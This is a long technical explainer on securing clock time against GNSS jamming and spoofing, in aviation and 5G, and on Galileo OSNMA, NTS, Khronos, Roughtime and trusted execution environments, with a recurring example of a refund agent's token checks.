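### Jamming and spoofing

EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes two kinds of deliberate interference. Jamming is radio interference that stops a receiver from picking up the satellites. Spoofing uses counterfeit satellite signals to make the receiver calculate a wrong position or time. Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems lose their signal. EASA considers spoofing the greater safety risk because crews may take longer to detect it, and no cockpit alert distinguishes the two.

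A device that loses the satellite signal falls back on its oscillator, which may drift by a few seconds a day, whereas a spoofed signal can change the date by years almost immediately.

Receivers check satellite signals against each other. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) explains that the traditional check repeats the position calculation, leaving out one satellite each time. If one result fits much better than the others, the satellite left out was probably faulty. This works for a single bad satellite but does not detect a spoofer who replaces all the signals with a consistent set, just as comparing three time servers does not help when all three give the same false time.

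### An airliner whose clocks jumped forward by years

In August 2024, Reuters reported the best-known case of spoofed time in Pearson's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say*. Ken Munro, founder of the British security firm Pen Test Partners, said at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas that the clocks on a major Western airline's aircraft had suddenly jumped forward by years. The aircraft lost its encrypted communications and spent weeks on the ground while engineers reset its systems by hand. Munro would not name the airline or the aircraft.

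Pen Test Partners' *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025) gives more detail about what appears to be the same case. Several onboard systems used GPS time to check digital certificates, and those checks failed when the time jumped forward. Passenger Wi-Fi was one of the first services to fail, because the link between the aircraft and the ground needs valid certificates. Some cabin crew services failed with it. Cockpit crews increasingly use satellite links too, and Pen Test Partners points out that modern aircraft also rely on signed software, whose certificates have validity dates.

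Pen Test Partners writes that the certificates were "not even valid yet", which must be a slip, because a clock that has moved forward by years makes certificates look expired. They look not yet valid only when the clock has moved back. The systems would refuse the certificates in either case, so the mistake doesn't undermine the rest of the story.

A bigger weakness is that both versions come from one firm, which was repeating others' reports. Neither gives a date, a location or an aircraft type. Other sources support the general pattern. OPSGROUP found that aircraft clocks had changed to dates in the past or well into the future during spoofing, that some crews reported Wi-Fi problems, and that repairs to receivers could take days or weeks. EASA lists misleading clocks and discarded datalink messages among the possible effects. ICAO (2026), the United Nations agency for civil aviation,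 included the clock, the datalink and Wi-Fi in a briefing on spoofing, but took the list from OPSGROUP, so the briefing is not independent confirmation.

The datalink lets controllers and pilots exchange text messages instead of speaking over the radio. Messages need to be fresh, because an instruction to climb may be dangerous if it arrives after the traffic has changed. The system checks this by comparing a message's timestamp with a clock. If the aircraft's clock and the ground's differ, a new message can appear to be old or from the future.

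Pen Test Partners states that the connection fails if the two clocks differ by more than a second. *It's all about Time*, a presentation by Alexander, the US Federal Aviation Administration's chief scientist for satellite navigation, describes an international rule with the same figure. Clocks must be within one second of official time wherever air traffic services use datalink, and within 30 seconds elsewhere. The rule covers clock accuracy, so it doesn't show that every link fails at a one-second difference. For example, Code7700's *Latency Timer* quotes an ICAO manual that sets the age limit for messages at 40 seconds on one class of aircraft.

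What happens beyond the limit depends on the equipment. OPSGROUP compares two datalink systems:

- The Aeronautical Telecommunication Network (ATN) compares the aircraft's date and time with those on the ground. The ground system can reject messages that look too old or appear to come from the future, and it can end the connection.
- The Future Air Navigation System (FANS) doesn't compare the two clocks, so messages continue to pass. If controllers have switched on a delay monitor, new messages may carry a warning that they are late, but the crew can still answer them.

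On ATN, therefore, a clock that is years wrong causes a failure that people notice, and controllers and pilots go back to voice radio. This adds to their workload and reduces the number of aircraft a controller can handle. However, OPSGROUP notes that an aircraft already logged on to ATN may mark incoming messages as invalid without showing this to the crew. According to the manual that Code7700 quotes, some aircraft discard a late message without telling the crew but notify the controller, who can then call by radio.

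Munro told Reuters that false time would not make an aircraft crash. The concern was that several small problems might build up into a serious one.

### Why the right time did not fix the aircraft

The return of the true signal was not enough to correct the clocks. Pen Test Partners explains that many GPS receivers accept a jump forward in time but refuse to go backwards. The rule is sensible because a signal with an earlier date may be an old recording. But once such a receiver has accepted a false future date, it treats the correct date as a possible attack. A receiver that accepted a 2030 date in 2024 could refuse the true time for six years.

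Pen Test Partners reports that in one case engineers had to rewrite the software on several systems, which kept the aircraft out of service for two weeks. The rule that prevented one kind of attack made the damage from another much harder to repair.

OPSGROUP describes a related problem with the satellites' orbit data. A receiver stores this data with a timestamp and replaces it when newer data arrives. If spoofed data carries a time a few hours in the future, real data looks older and the receiver may keep the false version. After the aircraft leaves the spoofed area, the clock and position can appear normal because the receiver is using other satellites. An hour or more later, the satellites for which the receiver has stored false orbit data rise into view, and the position gets worse while the time stays correct.

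OPSGROUP calls this scenario plausible and thinks it could explain what happened to a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on August 1, 2024. The aircraft was exposed to spoofing early in the flight, and its recorded track was erratic for the rest of the journey. OPSGROUP recommends a full reset after any exposure, because an ordinary restart may leave the false data in memory. Some receivers had to go back to the manufacturer.

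A harness for an AI agent could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the payment service from the refund example stores the latest time it has seen and refuses anything earlier. One false reading of 2030 would make every new five-minute token look years out of date, and refunds would stop until someone cleared the stored value. Without the rule, an attacker could turn the clock back and reuse expired tokens. A limit on forward jumps would reduce the risk of getting stuck but, like NTP's panic threshold, might need an exception at start-up.

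Alexander proposes making a system's own oscillator the main time source and switching the satellite receiver on only occasionally, at irregular times. Many aviation systems continuously adjust their oscillators to match GNSS, so false time reaches the oscillator too. A good oscillator can run alone for hours or days and still be accurate enough for many uses, and a distant attacker cannot spoof it while it runs alone. The receiver would still need checks whenever it is on. Alexander also notes that current aviation rules specify how accurate clocks should be but do not require them to withstand interference.

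EASA advises crews to compare satellite time with a source that doesn't depend on satellites. According to Pen Test Partners, the usual handbook procedure for pilots who suspect spoofing is to switch to local time. The firm thinks this puts too much of the burden on the pilot.

### How common false time is

Interference with satellite signals is widespread, but the available counts measure different things. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites ICAO figures of 25,756 jamming reports and 10,497 spoofing reports from January 2023 to September 2024. OPSGROUP counted 41,000 spoofed flights from July 15 to August 15, 2024, using position data that aircraft broadcast. That is almost four times the number of spoofing reports in the ICAO figures, which cover 21 months. The ICAO figures come from a regional report, so the two counts don't cover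 exactly the same flights, but the gap suggests that many cases go unreported.

More recent figures show no sign of decline. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told ICAO that Russian jamming and spoofing had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). The airline association IATA found that reported jamming was 67 percent higher in 2025 than in 2023 and spoofing 193 percent higher, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). In July 2026 EASA judged that the interference was still becoming more intense and sophisticated.

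None of these figures counts false time separately from false position, and the sources disagree about how rare false time is. Pen Test Partners refers to "a small number of reports" in which spoofing changed the time as well as the position. OPSGROUP describes a false date and time as typical of spoofing and says that spoofed future dates appear regularly. Both could be right if small errors are common and jumps of years are rare. An error of a few hours could pass a certificate check but would still disrupt an ATN datalink.

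Most of this false time is probably a side effect of spoofing aimed at others. OPSGROUP attributes almost all spoofing to states involved in regional conflicts, and found no case of anyone directly targeting a civilian aircraft. Reuters reports that many of the transmitters are meant to confuse drones and missiles. An organization can therefore lose trusted time by operating near someone else's target, even if nobody is attacking it.

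### Base stations in Ankara

Mobile networks need far more accurate time than aircraft do. In many 5G networks, base stations and phones take short turns transmitting on the same frequency. Neighbouring base stations have to switch from transmitting to receiving at the same time, because a late station would still be transmitting while its neighbours were receiving the much weaker signals from phones.

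The largest time error 5G permits is 1.5 microseconds, according to Forrester (2022), in *Türk Telekom claims 5G first*. The refund agent's five-minute token lasts 200 million times as long. Even an oscillator that is off by one part in ten billion would exceed the limit after a little over four hours, so a base station needs a continuing time reference.

Türk Telekom, the Turkish operator, and Calnex, which makes equipment for testing network timing, measured what happened to base stations during the NATO summit in Ankara on July 7 and 8, 2026. Umut Keten and Bryan Hovey presented the findings at an industry conference in Geneva. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, summarizes them in *Telecom relying just on GNSS disrupted* (2026).

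A base station can receive time from satellites and through the operator's network. During the interference, a station that lost the satellite signal had no second source to check the network's time against. If the network's time was wrong, the station kept transmitting with badly wrong timing. This could cause poor service or none, including on other operators' networks.

RNTF's summary does not give the size of the errors, the number of stations affected, or the reason the network's time was wrong. One possible cause is unequal delays in the two directions between a clock and its time source, which also cause errors in NTP clients. A difference of only three microseconds produces an error equal to the whole 5G allowance.

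A second time source that doesn't depend on satellites can keep a network running when they are unavailable. In 2022 Türk Telekom announced that it was the first operator to use a particular system of this kind to distribute time for 5G, and reported errors of only 5 to 45 nanoseconds in two regions. But if the second source develops a fault while satellites are unavailable, an individual station may have no other clock that would reveal it.

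A timing fault in one operator's network can also disrupt another operator's network. Mielke (2021), writing for the test equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz, explains that when two operators' networks keep the same time, interference between them affects at most the signals going to phones, and the periods when base stations receive from phones stay clear. Without common timing, one operator's stations can interfere with those periods on the other's network. The second operator may then receive complaints about a fault that the first operator's equipment doesn't show. This is one reason more countries are setting timing requirements that apply across operators.

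The airliner's error showed up because its systems compared the false time with something outside the aircraft, such as the dates in a certificate or the clock on the ground. The Ankara base stations could no longer make such a comparison. A payment service with a slow clock is more like the base stations, because it also keeps working without raising an alarm.

### Galileo's signal authentication

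Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) defends against forged signals. According to Wang and colleagues, it is the only such service in operation. It would not have protected systems that took their time from GPS, such as the airliner's.

The satellite broadcasts its orbit and time data with short authentication codes, called tags, which it calculates from the data and a secret key. It publishes the key later, and the receiver then repeats the calculation. If the result matches the tag, the receiver marks the data as authentic.

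The receiver also has to confirm that the key came from Galileo. The operator creates the keys in a chain by applying a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse:

Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁)

Galileo makes the keys in one order and publishes them in reverse. A receiver can check a new key by hashing it repeatedly until it reaches the first key in the chain, which Galileo has signed. Nobody can reverse the hash to calculate a key that Galileo has not yet published.

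Once a key is public, however, anyone can use it to make a valid tag for false data, so the receiver must be sure that a tag arrived before Galileo published the key for that tag. *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024) puts the gap between tag and key at 30 seconds, so the receiver must know the time to within 30 seconds to rely on the standard tags. For a slower type of tag, Galileo publishes the key another 300 seconds later, which allows an error of up to 330 seconds.

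A key works rather like a credential that expires after 30 seconds. If the receiver's clock is two minutes slow, a key that became public a minute ago may still appear secret, and the receiver can accept a forgery. A payment service whose clock is slow can accept an expired token for the same reason.

OSNMA therefore needs a roughly correct time before it can provide a more accurate one. The receiver may get that starting time from its internal clock, a host computer or a time server. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) used timestamps from a 2015 study of NTP to examine how often ordinary clocks would be accurate enough for this kind of authentication. Many clocks would probably have failed, and a large number gave the year as 1970, the usual starting point for computer clocks. The data is old, and the timestamps may not have come from the clocks that a satellite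 receiver would use, so the result is better evidence of a plausible risk than of a current failure rate.

Wang and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker can influence the receiver's starting time as well as the satellite signal. The receiver checks only that the two agree, so the check passes if both are wrong by the same amount. In experiments on two commercial and two software-based receivers, every attack they tried passed authentication without breaking the cryptography and made the receivers report false locations and times. The attacker needed a transmitter near the receiver, strong enough to drown out the real signal, and a way to change the receiver's local clock, for example through unauthenticated network time.

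The forged signals had to carry a time in the past, because the attacker could use only keys that Galileo had already published. Setting a clock back can make expired credentials appear valid again.

Even when the receiver's clock is right, OSNMA cannot prevent jamming. It also authenticates a signal's content without proving when the signal should have arrived, so it can still accept genuine signals that an attacker records and retransmits within the 30-second allowance. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of this on a receiver that supported OSNMA. An error of under 30 seconds would slightly extend the life of a five-minute token, but it could be up to 20 million times the timing limit for a 5G base station.

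The European Space Agency has looked for a safer way to supply the starting time. ESA's *TWIST Final Presentation* (2026) describes a project led by Thales Alenia Space that would send secure but less precise time through telecommunications satellites, mainly for receivers that use OSNMA. A receiver with an internet connection can instead get its starting time from an NTP server if it can authenticate the reply.

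## Authenticated network time: NTS and Roughtime

Network Time Security (NTS) lets a client confirm which server sent an NTP reply and that nobody changed the reply on the way. The IETF published the standard in September 2020. NTS does not help when a genuine server gives the wrong time. Two other designs address that problem. Khronos queries small random samples of a long list of servers and compares their answers. Roughtime makes servers sign their answers, so a client can prove to others that two servers contradicted each other.

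### How NTS works

Franke, Sibold and colleagues, in *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, divide the protocol into two stages. In the first, the client and a key server agree on secret keys over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects connections to websites:

1. The client connects to the key server on TCP port 4460. Ordinary NTP messages use a different port, UDP 123.
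2. The key server presents a certificate. The client checks that a certificate authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the certificate carries the server's name, and that the current date falls within the validity period.
3. Each side calculates the same two keys from the TLS session. One key is for authenticating the client's requests and the other is for the server's replies.
4. The key server tells the client which time server to use and sends it a supply of cookies. It then closes the connection and keeps no record of the client.

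A cookie contains the two keys, encrypted so that only the servers can read them. The client stores its cookies and sends one with each request, so the time server does not have to store every client's keys, which would be impractical for a public server with very many clients.

In the second stage, the client sends an NTP request with a cookie, a random identifier of at least 32 bytes, and an authentication tag (a short code calculated from the message and the first key). The time server opens the cookie, recovers both keys and checks the tag. Its reply contains the usual timestamps, the same identifier, a tag made with the second key, and a new cookie. The client discards the reply if the identifier or the tag is wrong. Otherwise, it calculates its clock offset from the four timestamps as in plain NTP.

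The identifier is a nonce, like T1 in plain NTP, but it is much harder to guess because it has at least 256 random bits, compared with roughly 32 for T1. An attacker on the network path can still copy it, but cannot make a valid tag without the key. NTS leaves the timestamps unencrypted because the time is not secret. It replaces the cookies constantly so that an observer cannot use a repeated cookie to follow a laptop from one network to another.

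### What an authenticated reply proves

A valid reply proves that it came from a server the client chose to trust, that it answers the client's latest request and that nobody altered it. If an attacker diverts the client to another server, the client rejects that server unless the attacker has the private key for a certificate with the right name. The name check is strict. RDEM Systems, a French company that runs and measures time servers, describes in *Must NTS be proven end to end?* (2026) asking Chrony, a widely used NTP client, to contact a German time server through an alias. Chrony reached the right machine but refused to use it because the certificate listed only the machine's main name.

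An authenticated reply can still give the wrong time. If the Naval Observatory's servers had offered NTS in 2012, clients would have received the year 2000 with valid authentication tags. More recently, *BigTime* (2026), a study of the biggest public time services, found three Microsoft servers up to 50 milliseconds off for several hours.

NTS also authenticates only the connection between a client and its server. A stratum 2 server gets its time from another server, perhaps over plain NTP, and its clients cannot tell whether that connection was authenticated. In August 2026 RDEM Systems found 265 servers that delivered authenticated time, of which 75 were stratum 1. It could identify the server that 156 of the others followed. Only 59 of those followed a server known to offer NTS, and outsiders cannot check whether they used it. In 142 cases the connection crossed the public internet, where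 an attacker might be able to interfere with it. Stratum 1 servers are not necessarily safer, because one that accepts a forged satellite signal will pass on the false time with a valid tag.

Cryptography cannot prevent delay, so an attacker who holds back one of the messages can still shift the client's estimate by up to half the round-trip time.

An attacker can also block port 4460 and hope that the client falls back to plain NTP. Franke and colleagues advise developers to allow this only if the user explicitly asks for it. A client that follows this advice fails closed in that it refuses unauthenticated time. But as with NTP's panic threshold, a machine with no usable server keeps running on its uncorrected clock, and the attacker can only wait for that clock to drift.

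### Checking a certificate without a correct clock

NTS has a circular dependency. The client must check the server's certificate to get trusted time, but it needs a roughly correct clock to check the certificate's dates. Many small devices have no battery-powered clock and start up with the date set to 1970. Every current certificate is not yet valid on that date, so a strict client rejects them all and never gets the correct time.

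Ignoring the dates would solve this but would remove the protection that expiry provides. Someone who had stolen the private key of a long-expired certificate could then impersonate the server. Franke and colleagues consider no solution perfect and list several partial ones:

- The client can ask the operating system whether trusted software has already set the clock, and check dates strictly if so.
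- An administrator can require strict checks at all times, which suits machines with a battery-powered clock.
- The client can save the time to disk regularly and refuse any certificate that expired before the last saved time.
- The client can check that the time it receives falls within the validity period of the server's certificate.
- The client can use several servers, so that an attacker with one stolen key is in the minority.

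The third and fourth measures limit the attack but don't prevent it. Suppose a device without a battery-powered clock saved the time on June 1, 2026, and then stayed off until December 1. An attacker has the key for a certificate that was valid from June 15 to September 13. The certificate expired after the last saved time, so the device accepts it. The attacker must give a time within those 90 days, which leaves the device's clock between 79 and 169 days slow. The attacker can't set the clock back to 1970, but the error is still far too large for checking short-lived tokens.

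A device that has been off only briefly may avoid the problem. The standard recommends that clients keep an unused cookie and its keys on disk so they can resume after a restart without another certificate check. This works only while the server can still decrypt the cookie. In the suggested design, servers change the key that encrypts cookies about once a day and keep a limited number of old keys.

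A server operator in the forum thread *NTS Pool experiments* reported this problem with Chrony, which could remain unsynchronized after starting because the clock was too far off to validate any NTS certificate. Adding plain NTP servers to set the initial time got around this, but it let an attacker supply the time used to check the certificates.

### Ubuntu's default settings

Ubuntu Linux turned NTS on for ordinary users, who would probably never have configured it themselves. Märdian (2025), in *PSA*, announced that Chrony would replace timesyncd from version 25.10, released in October 2025. The main reason was that cryptography needs trustworthy time, for example to check certificates. The change added 803 kilobytes to the system.

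According to Ubuntu's *Synchronize time using chrony*, the default configuration uses one server from each of four groups, all with NTS. This is a large improvement on timesyncd because a network attacker can no longer simply forge their replies. But Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, runs these servers, so the four sources are no more independent than the two at the Naval Observatory were.

Ubuntu adds a fifth source, the bootstrap server, for machines whose clocks are badly wrong. The other servers have certificates from Let's Encrypt, a public certificate authority, but Ubuntu issues the bootstrap server's certificate itself and installs a copy on every machine. The operator in *NTS Pool experiments* explained that this certificate is valid for an extremely long time so that even a device with no battery-powered clock can accept it. Once the device gets a roughly correct date from the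 bootstrap server, it can check the other certificates normally.

The drawback is that expiry no longer protects against a stolen key. Someone who obtained the bootstrap server's private key could impersonate the server until Ubuntu replaced the certificate on each machine, and a machine that was switched off would not get the replacement. The configuration limits the damage by assigning this certificate to the bootstrap server alone and preferring the other four sources. However, a machine with a badly wrong clock cannot check those four, so it has nothing to compare the bootstrap server's answer with. The arrangement adds another key for Ubuntu to protect but no new party to trust, since users already trust Ubuntu to supply their operating system.

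Ubuntu's default configuration also lets chrony accept time servers suggested by the local network, and these may use plain NTP. An administrator can switch this off, which makes sense for a laptop that connects to strangers' wireless networks.

Ubuntu plans to replace Chrony with NTPD-RS, another full NTP client. Under the schedule in Ubuntu's *ntpd-rs*, it will be available for testing in version 26.10 and become the default in 27.04, due in April 2027. NTPD-RS is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors behind security flaws in C programs such as Chrony. Let's Encrypt has used NTPD-RS in production since June 2024. The developers still have to match the restrictions Ubuntu places on Chrony, which limit what an attacker could do after taking over the program.

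The change of language makes the client harder to break into but does not affect which servers it trusts. If the payment service from the refund example ran on Ubuntu 25.10, NTS would protect its clock from most network forgery with either program. An administrator, or an agent with administrator rights, could still set the clock directly or choose different servers.

### How widely NTS is used

Few public time servers offer NTS. RDEM Systems' *World map of NTP and NTS* reports that 310 of the 5,968 machines it measured on October 25, 2026, or about 5 percent, delivered authenticated time. Leaving out machines that did not answer at all raises the figure to about 6 percent. Europe had 217 of the 310. The United States had 27, out of 1,097 machines measured there.

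RDEM Systems checked servers from six networks and counted only those that completed the key exchange and then supplied authenticated time. The second requirement matters because in August, ten servers completed the key exchange from all six networks but never delivered authenticated time. The company searched some countries more thoroughly than others, so its map is not a complete count. It also has a stake in the subject because it runs 17 of the 310 servers.

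The share of servers can differ from the share of clients, because one large service can have more users than thousands of small ones. But most large services do not offer NTS either. Of the providers in *BigTime*, only Cloudflare does. Microsoft's service still uses NTP version 3, while NTS requires version 4.

Default clients are another obstacle to NTS adoption. In *Could you tell me the time?*, a talk from early 2026, Nijveld knew of no SNTP client that supported NTS. The default clients on Windows and macOS are SNTP clients, so users of those systems would have to install a full NTP client to use NTS. Nijveld works on NTPD-RS at the Trifecta Tech Foundation, which was also adding NTS to timesyncd. *Securing time with NTS*, the summary of the talk, describes adoption so far as "very little".

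Many clients get time from the NTP Pool, a group of about 5,000 servers run mostly by volunteers under the shared name pool.ntp.org. NTS does not fit this arrangement because its certificates identify servers by name. If every volunteer held a certificate for pool.ntp.org, any of them could impersonate the others.

Nijveld described two possible solutions. In the first, a central key server holds the certificate, arranges keys with one of the volunteers' servers and passes the cookies to the client. Existing NTS clients would work without changes, but the time servers would need new software. *NTS extensions for enabling pools* (Venhoek, 2026) proposes an experimental standard for this approach. In the second, the pool lists its servers in domain name records, and the client contacts one of them under that server's own name. Clients would need changes, and the records must carry DNSSEC signatures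 to prevent forgery. A trial pool was running in early 2026.

Either solution would confirm that a reply came from a member of the pool, but a dishonest volunteer with valid keys could still send the wrong time.

### Khronos

Khronos, originally called Chronos, is designed to get the right time even when some servers send false times. The IETF published a specification for it in February 2024. The client builds a list of hundreds of servers through repeated domain name lookups. For each check, it queries a small random sample, discards the lowest third and the highest third of the answers, and averages the rest. It accepts the average only if the remaining answers are close to each other and to its own clock. Otherwise it takes another sample, and after several failures it queries the whole list.

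With a sample of 15, the client discards the five lowest and five highest answers and keeps the middle five. Suppose nine of the 15 are false, just under two thirds. The six honest answers cannot all be among the five discarded at one end. Either at least one honest answer survives, and the other survivors must be close to it, or the survivors all lie between honest answers. In both cases the average of the survivors is roughly right.

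An attacker therefore needs at least ten of the 15. If a quarter of the servers on a large list are false, the chance that a random sample includes ten or more of them is about 1 in 1,260. The attacker also has to succeed repeatedly to move the clock far, because the client rejects an average that is too far from its current time. Deutsch, Rozen-Schiff and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2018, calculated that even a powerful attacker on the network would need more than 20 years to shift a client by 100 milliseconds.

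That calculation depends on the share of the list that the attacker controls. If half the servers are false, the chance of drawing ten or more of them rises to about 15 percent, and if three quarters are false, to about 85 percent. Later research looked at ways an attacker could increase that share.

The first was to corrupt domain name lookups. *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (2020) showed that attackers who could not see a client's traffic could plant false records in name servers and direct the client to their own time servers. It found Khronos more susceptible than plain NTP. Khronos builds its server list from many lookups, which gives an attacker more opportunities, and random sampling does not help once most of the list is false. Signed domain names would prevent the attack, but only one of the time services examined, Cloudflare's, had a signed name, and at most 29 percent of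 clients checked signatures. NTS also stops this redirection, since the attacker's servers would not have the right certificates.

An attacker can also join the NTP Pool. Perry, Rozen-Schiff and Schapira showed in 2021 that adding malicious servers to the pool was easy and that a fairly small number could influence the time across a whole country. NTS does not prevent this, because the malicious servers are genuine members of the pool.

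*On Borrowed Time* (2026) followed up this work with nine months of data on more than 15,000 active and inactive servers. Only 19.7 percent of the active ones were fully independent of other servers in the pool, judging by their addresses, accounts and network connections. In 90 percent of countries, an attacker who used this data could capture most of the pool's traffic with ten or fewer servers. These results make it hard to justify Khronos's assumption that an attacker will control only a modest share of the servers a client finds, though they do not refute its mathematics.

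### How Roughtime works

Roughtime gives the time to within a few seconds and produces evidence when servers disagree. NTS cannot produce such evidence because the client and server share keys. A client could show someone a saved reply with the year 2000 and a valid tag, but it could have made the tag itself. Roughtime servers instead sign their replies with a private key that only the server holds, and anyone can check the signature with the server's public key.

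*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes an exchange in which the client sends each server a random 32-byte nonce. The server replies with a midpoint, which is its reading of the time, and a radius, which is its margin of error in whole seconds. A midpoint of 12:00:00 with a radius of 10 seconds means the true time was between 11:59:50 and 12:00:10 when the server handled the request. The server signs the reply together with a value calculated from the request, so the signature must be newer than the nonce, and nobody can pass off an old reply as fresh.

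Signing takes much more computation than making an NTS tag, so a Roughtime server can answer many requests with one signature. It combines the hashes of the requests in pairs until a single value remains, signs that value, and sends each client the hashes needed to confirm that its request was included.

A Roughtime client does not need a correct clock to check a server's reply. The server's long-term public key comes with the client's software and has no expiry date. The server signs its replies with a temporary key that has a validity period, but the client compares that period with the time in the reply, not with its own clock. This avoids the circularity in NTS, but someone who steals a temporary key can later use it to sign times from the period when it was valid, and a client without a roughly correct clock will accept them. Ladd and Dansarie therefore require clients to query at least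 three servers run by different parties.

The client queries the servers one after another and links their replies in a chain. It calculates the nonce for the second server by hashing the first server's whole reply with a new random value. The second server therefore cannot have signed its reply before the first reply existed, so the chain proves the order of the replies.

Let *M* be a midpoint and *R* a radius. If reply *i* came before reply *j*, the client checks that

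Mᵢ − Rᵢ ≤ Mⱼ + Rⱼ

The left side is the earliest time at which server *i* could have replied, and the right side is the latest time at which server *j* could have replied. If both servers are correct, the range of possible times for the earlier reply cannot fall entirely after the range for the later one.

Suppose server A is right and server B is ten minutes slow. This example omits the third server for brevity. The client asks B first, and each query takes about half a second.

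| Query | Server | Midpoint | Radius | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 11:50:00 | 10 s | 11:49:50 | 11:50:10 |
| 2 | A | 12:00:00 | 10 s | 11:59:50 | 12:00:10 |
| 3 | B | 11:50:01 | 10 s | 11:49:51 | 11:50:11 |

The intervals of A and B do not overlap, but the first two replies pass the check because 11:49:50 is earlier than 12:00:10. Only half a second passed between the two replies, but the client cannot prove this to anyone else, so an outsider cannot rule out that it waited ten minutes before asking A.

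The third reply rules out that explanation. The chain proves that B answered after A, yet B's latest possible time is 9 minutes and 39 seconds before A's earliest, so at least one server must be wrong. The client has to go through its list of servers twice in the same order because, with a single pass, a server whose clock is behind could escape detection if it came first.

The client can then send the replies and the random values to whoever maintains its server list. Ladd and Dansarie call this a malfeasance report. Anyone can repeat the calculations. The report proves a contradiction but does not show which server is wrong or whether the error was deliberate. If a third server agrees with A, B is probably wrong. Ladd and Dansarie leave it to others to decide how to judge reports and remove servers, and suggest that the process could be as simple as people reviewing cases on an online forum.

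Roughtime also cannot detect servers that are all wrong by the same amount, because their replies are consistent with each other. A server could avoid contradictions by giving a very large radius, although the client would see that the answer was imprecise.

Roughtime includes a test for clients that don't check signatures. Such a client would normally work as well as any other, so nobody would notice the fault. Ladd and Dansarie recommend that servers deliberately send a small share of faulty replies, some with a wrong time and an invalid signature. A client that skips the check will then sometimes accept the wrong time even when the servers are honest, which gives its developers a chance to discover the mistake.

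### Using Roughtime with NTP

A few seconds' accuracy is enough to check a certificate, so a device can use Roughtime to get the date, check its NTS servers' certificates, and then get more accurate time from those servers. Roughtime does the same job here as Ubuntu's bootstrap server but spreads trust over several operators. The device still depends on whoever supplies its list of servers and keys, and it needs updates to learn that a server has become untrustworthy.

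Roughtime can also limit how far false NTP replies can move a clock. If a Roughtime measurement has a possible error of σ seconds and the machine's oscillator has a rate error of at most φ, then after *d* seconds the possible error has grown to

σ + *d*φ

For example, with an initial error of up to 10 seconds and an oscillator accurate to 50 parts per million, the clock could be off by up to about 14.3 seconds after a day. The client can reject any NTP measurement outside that range, a far tighter limit than NTP's panic threshold. A shift of 14 seconds would have little effect on the refund agent's five-minute token.

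On March 17, 2026, the IETF's steering group approved Roughtime for publication as an Experimental RFC, a category for protocols that need more practical experience. RFCs are the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards and related work. At the end of March, the document was still with the editors and had no number. Roughtime's signature method will need to be replaced before quantum computers can break it.

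There is little evidence of how widely Roughtime is used. The approval notice mentions "several existing implementations". In *Document Action*, McDonald (2026) forwarded the notice to a mailing list for printing standards and added that cloud and content delivery companies already use Roughtime widely, but gave no names or figures. Neither the notice nor the specification lists public servers. A device maker would need at least three servers run by separate operators, and someone to maintain the list.

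## Clocks on machines whose operator is not trusted

NTS and Roughtime protect the time in transit to a computer, but the computer's administrator can still change the time its programs read. Suppose the online shop moves its payment service to a rented server. The shop wants the service to refuse expired tokens even if an employee of the hosting company interferes, but that employee controls the server's operating system or hypervisor.

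### What a TEE shields

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine, shielded from the software that runs the host. Intel's SGX shields a region of a program's memory, called an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX shield a whole virtual machine. If the payment service checks tokens inside an enclave, the host cannot change the token's expiry time or the code that compares it with the current time. But the current time comes from outside the enclave, and the enclave depends on the host in three ways to get it:

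- **Timer access.** Intel and AMD processors have a timestamp counter that programs use to measure elapsed time. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) explains that enclaves on the first generation of SGX had to get its value through the operating system, which could change it. Second-generation enclaves can read the counter directly, but privileged software can still alter it while the enclave is not running.
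- **Scheduling.** The operating system decides when the enclave runs and can pause it at any moment.
- **Network messages.** The host carries the enclave's messages to and from time servers and can delay them.

Encryption prevents the host from forging a reading, but the host can still delay its use. Suppose the enclave receives a correct reading of 12:04:50 and the host then pauses it for ten minutes. When the enclave resumes, it compares 12:04:50 with the token's expiry time of 12:05 and accepts a token that expired almost ten minutes earlier.

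Network time has the same problem. NTP bounds the error from network delay using the client's own measurement of the round trip, so if the host can slow the client's clock, a long delay may look short.

### Intel's trusted time service

Intel originally provided SGX enclaves with a time service, which read a protected clock in the Converged Security and Management Engine, a separate controller in the computer. According to *SvTPM* (2019), the service counted seconds from a reference point. An enclave could therefore measure how long a permission had lasted, but it had to get the date elsewhere.

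The operating system could not alter these readings because they were encrypted, but it delivered them and so could delay them. Anwar and Srivastava found in *Applications and Challenges in Securing Time* that delays of up to one second per message added up to errors of several seconds in an enclave's measurements. Errors of that size would hardly affect a token valid for five minutes, but a malicious operating system could delay messages longer.

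A user called SunnySun asked about such delays on Intel's support forum. Intel's support staff described a value that shows whether the time source changed between two readings, but that value does not show whether a reading arrived late.

Intel removed the service from its Linux software in 2020. Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen knew of no official reason when they wrote *T3E* (2023), but support staff gave two on the forum. In a thread started by Jangid__Mohit_Kumar, they said that servers were the biggest market for SGX and almost none had the management engine. They confirmed that this was a market decision and not a response to a security problem. They also told SunnySun that computer makers had to accept a licence for the service, which they could do when installing Windows at the factory but could not do for Linux.

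SGX offered no way to get trusted time on a Linux server, according to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, last reviewed in August 2021. Intel suggested that the enclave call an outside time source through the unprotected part of the program, but this again lets the host delay the answer.

### TimeSeal and T3E

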